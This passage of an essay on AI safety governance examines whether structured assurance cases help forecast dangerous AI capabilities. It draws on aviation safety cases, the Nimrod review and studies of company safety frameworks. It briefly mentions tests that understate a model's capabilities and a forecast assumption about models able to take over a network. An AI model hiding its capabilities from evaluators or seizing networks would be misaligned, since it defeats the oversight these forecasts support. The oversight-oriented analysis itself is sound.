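Habli and colleagues, three York engineers who support safety cases, call the evidence for the value of these cases "weak". Habli and Alexander reached this conclusion at about the time they proposed assurance cases for COVID-19 models. The alternatives are no better supported. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though software in fields such as aviation has a good safety record. A company therefore can't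 avoid the problem by choosing a method already shown to work.

Habli and colleagues sketch a useful study comparing aircraft software projects that use a structured safety case with projects that keep only a list of hazards or the standard certification documents. Researchers would assess whether the safety cases helped engineers understand the dangers, and would count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for a familiar system such as wheel brakes, but would reduce incidents for a novel one such as an aircraft that taxis by itself. If they are right, forecasts of AI capabilities are good candidates for such arguments, because both the problem and the methods are new. The study would be expensive, and its results would come too late to guide forecasts of next year's models.

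A company could test the effect on readers much sooner. None of the studies above gave one group of readers a structured case and another group the same material as an ordinary report. An experimenter could plant an error in a capability forecast, such as an elicitation report for the wrong version of the model, and count how many readers in each group find it. If 40% of readers found the error in the ordinary report and 60% in the structured case, about 100 readers per group would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One group should get a structured case without diagrams, because the benefit may come from the structure alone. Heavner and Holloway (2017) propose two text-based notations for people who are less comfortable with diagrams.

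Such an experiment would not measure any benefit to the author. An engineer who has to explain why the indicator tracks the dangerous ability may notice that the evidence is weak and gather more before anyone else reads the case. Finding out how often this happens would require a study that follows authors as they work.

### Language models as critics

Expert reviewers are scarce. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues) describes reviews as manual, labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise, and proposes using software to help. Language models are a natural choice because they can read a whole case in minutes and suggest defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters into types, which would give a person or a model a list to work through.

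A long list of doubts is easy to produce, so the number a model generates is a poor measure of its usefulness. Suppose it suggests 60 doubts about a forecast, six of them serious, and an engineer needs half an hour to deal with each of the 60. That is 30 hours of work for six useful findings, which is worthwhile if nobody else would have found them but not if a colleague could have found five in an afternoon. Researchers should count the serious errors that a model finds and human reviewers miss. In the study by Barrett and colleagues, fifty copies of GPT-4o mini rated doubts about a safety case, which is easier than finding new ones.

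Automation could also remove one of the main benefits of safety cases. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system better, which might not happen if software did the work. A company that wants this benefit should write the first version itself and use a language model only to look for flaws in it. It should also be cautious about using the model whose progress it is forecasting, because that model may not detect how far tests understate its capabilities.

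### What a challenge needs besides a diagram

Nobody made BAE Systems explain the open hazards in the Nimrod case before it went into use. The crews and maintainers had the expertise to challenge the case but no access to it. QinetiQ's role gave it access, which it did not use. The handover took place during a slide presentation, which left little time to examine hundreds of pages.

A critic of an AI forecast needs access, expertise and time together. The critic has to see the evidence behind the claims, such as elicitation logs and scores of unreleased models, because a summary usually leaves out whatever would overturn it. Few critics will have all the expertise that even the worked example requires. They also need to finish early enough for their criticism to change the decision. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report was sound, but it came out in May.

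Finally, scrutiny requires someone who must respond to it, and AI companies were weak on this in 2025. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, the median was 18% and the highest score was Anthropic's 34%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, so a critic who won the argument often could not point to anything the company then had to do. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for companies' own work on risk than for holding the companies to account.

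They also note that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. The same applies to a forecast. If the company's assumed doubling time moves from three months to four between versions, a reader should be able to see who changed it, when, and on what evidence.

A simple rule would cover most of this. The company gives two named reviewers the full evidence at least four weeks before the decision. It must answer each objection in writing, and the person who decides must sign a statement that they have read the objections and the answers. The rule would have made it much harder to sign off the Nimrod case without reading it. It doesn't require a diagram, although a clear structure would help the reviewers point to the exact claim they doubt.

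### Cheaper ways to expose assumptions

AI companies can get some of the benefits of an assurance case with less work. The Aqua Book, the UK government's guide to producing reliable analysis, separates the roles of the person who commissions a model, the analysts who build it and the person who checks the analysts' quality assurance. It recommends more checking where more depends on the result. Applying this to a forecast would mean naming who is responsible for each role, which few AI companies have done.

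Standard documentation records what the analysts did and why. Uhrmacher, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication*, recommend documenting every simulation study's research question, assumptions and requirements, and the steps the modellers took. They also describe ways to write expectations about a simulation's results so that software can check them. A forecaster could do this with the rule that no new model should exceed 32 hours on 1 April.

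| Method | What it shows that the others may not | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aqua Book roles | Who checked the model and who accepted its weaknesses | A mistake that everyone involved shares |
| Standard documentation | Which choices the analysts made, and their reasons | Whether the conclusion depends on those choices |
| Open code and data | How the result changes when outsiders make other choices | Anything outside the data, such as unreleased models |
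| Published forecasts with scores | Whether past dates were too late or too certain | Why they were wrong |
| Assurance case | Which claims lose support when one assumption fails | Whether forecasts of this kind come true |

The examples so far in AI forecasting favour open data and scoring. Nguyen and Fithian could test METR's curve because they had the results for individual tasks, and later measurements showed that the seven-month trend had failed. An assurance case written in March 2025 might have listed a steady doubling time as an assumption, but it could not have shown that the assumption was false.

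Neither method would help with a model the company has not mentioned, or with the belief that no model below 64 hours can take over a network. Someone has to notice that the forecast relies on such assumptions before collecting data about them. An assurance case is most useful for assumptions like these, which do not appear in the spreadsheet.

A company could get most of the benefit of an assurance case by publishing a dated forecast with probabilities, the data behind it and a one-page list of the claims it relies on, then asking outsiders to look for flaws in the list. It could reserve a full assurance case for claims that hold up under this first review and would change the decision if they were false.

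### Keeping up with new models

The Nimrod case took four years. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double about 13 times in four years, so a company can't spend that long on a case. Even a case that takes much less time becomes a burden if the company releases a model every four weeks and writes a new case for each one. At 300 hours per case, 13 models a year would take 3,900 hours, or about two people working full-time.

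A forecast concerns a threshold, so it can cover many models. A new release adds a point to the trend and requires a new elicitation test, but the definition of the threshold and much of the evidence about the indicator stay the same. If each update takes 40 hours, the first case and 12 updates take 780 hours, a fifth of the time needed for 13 separate cases. This resembles Haddon-Cave's idea of one concise case that engineers maintain throughout an aircraft's life. Updating the case saves no time if a new training method changes how the indicator relates to the dangerous ability, because the company would then have to rebuild the argument.

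Habli and colleagues point out that money for a safety case is likely to come out of another safety activity. So even if the case takes only 780 hours, the fair comparison is with what the same people would otherwise have done in that time. If they would have spent it on elicitation, the company may end up with a better argument based on a less reliable time horizon.
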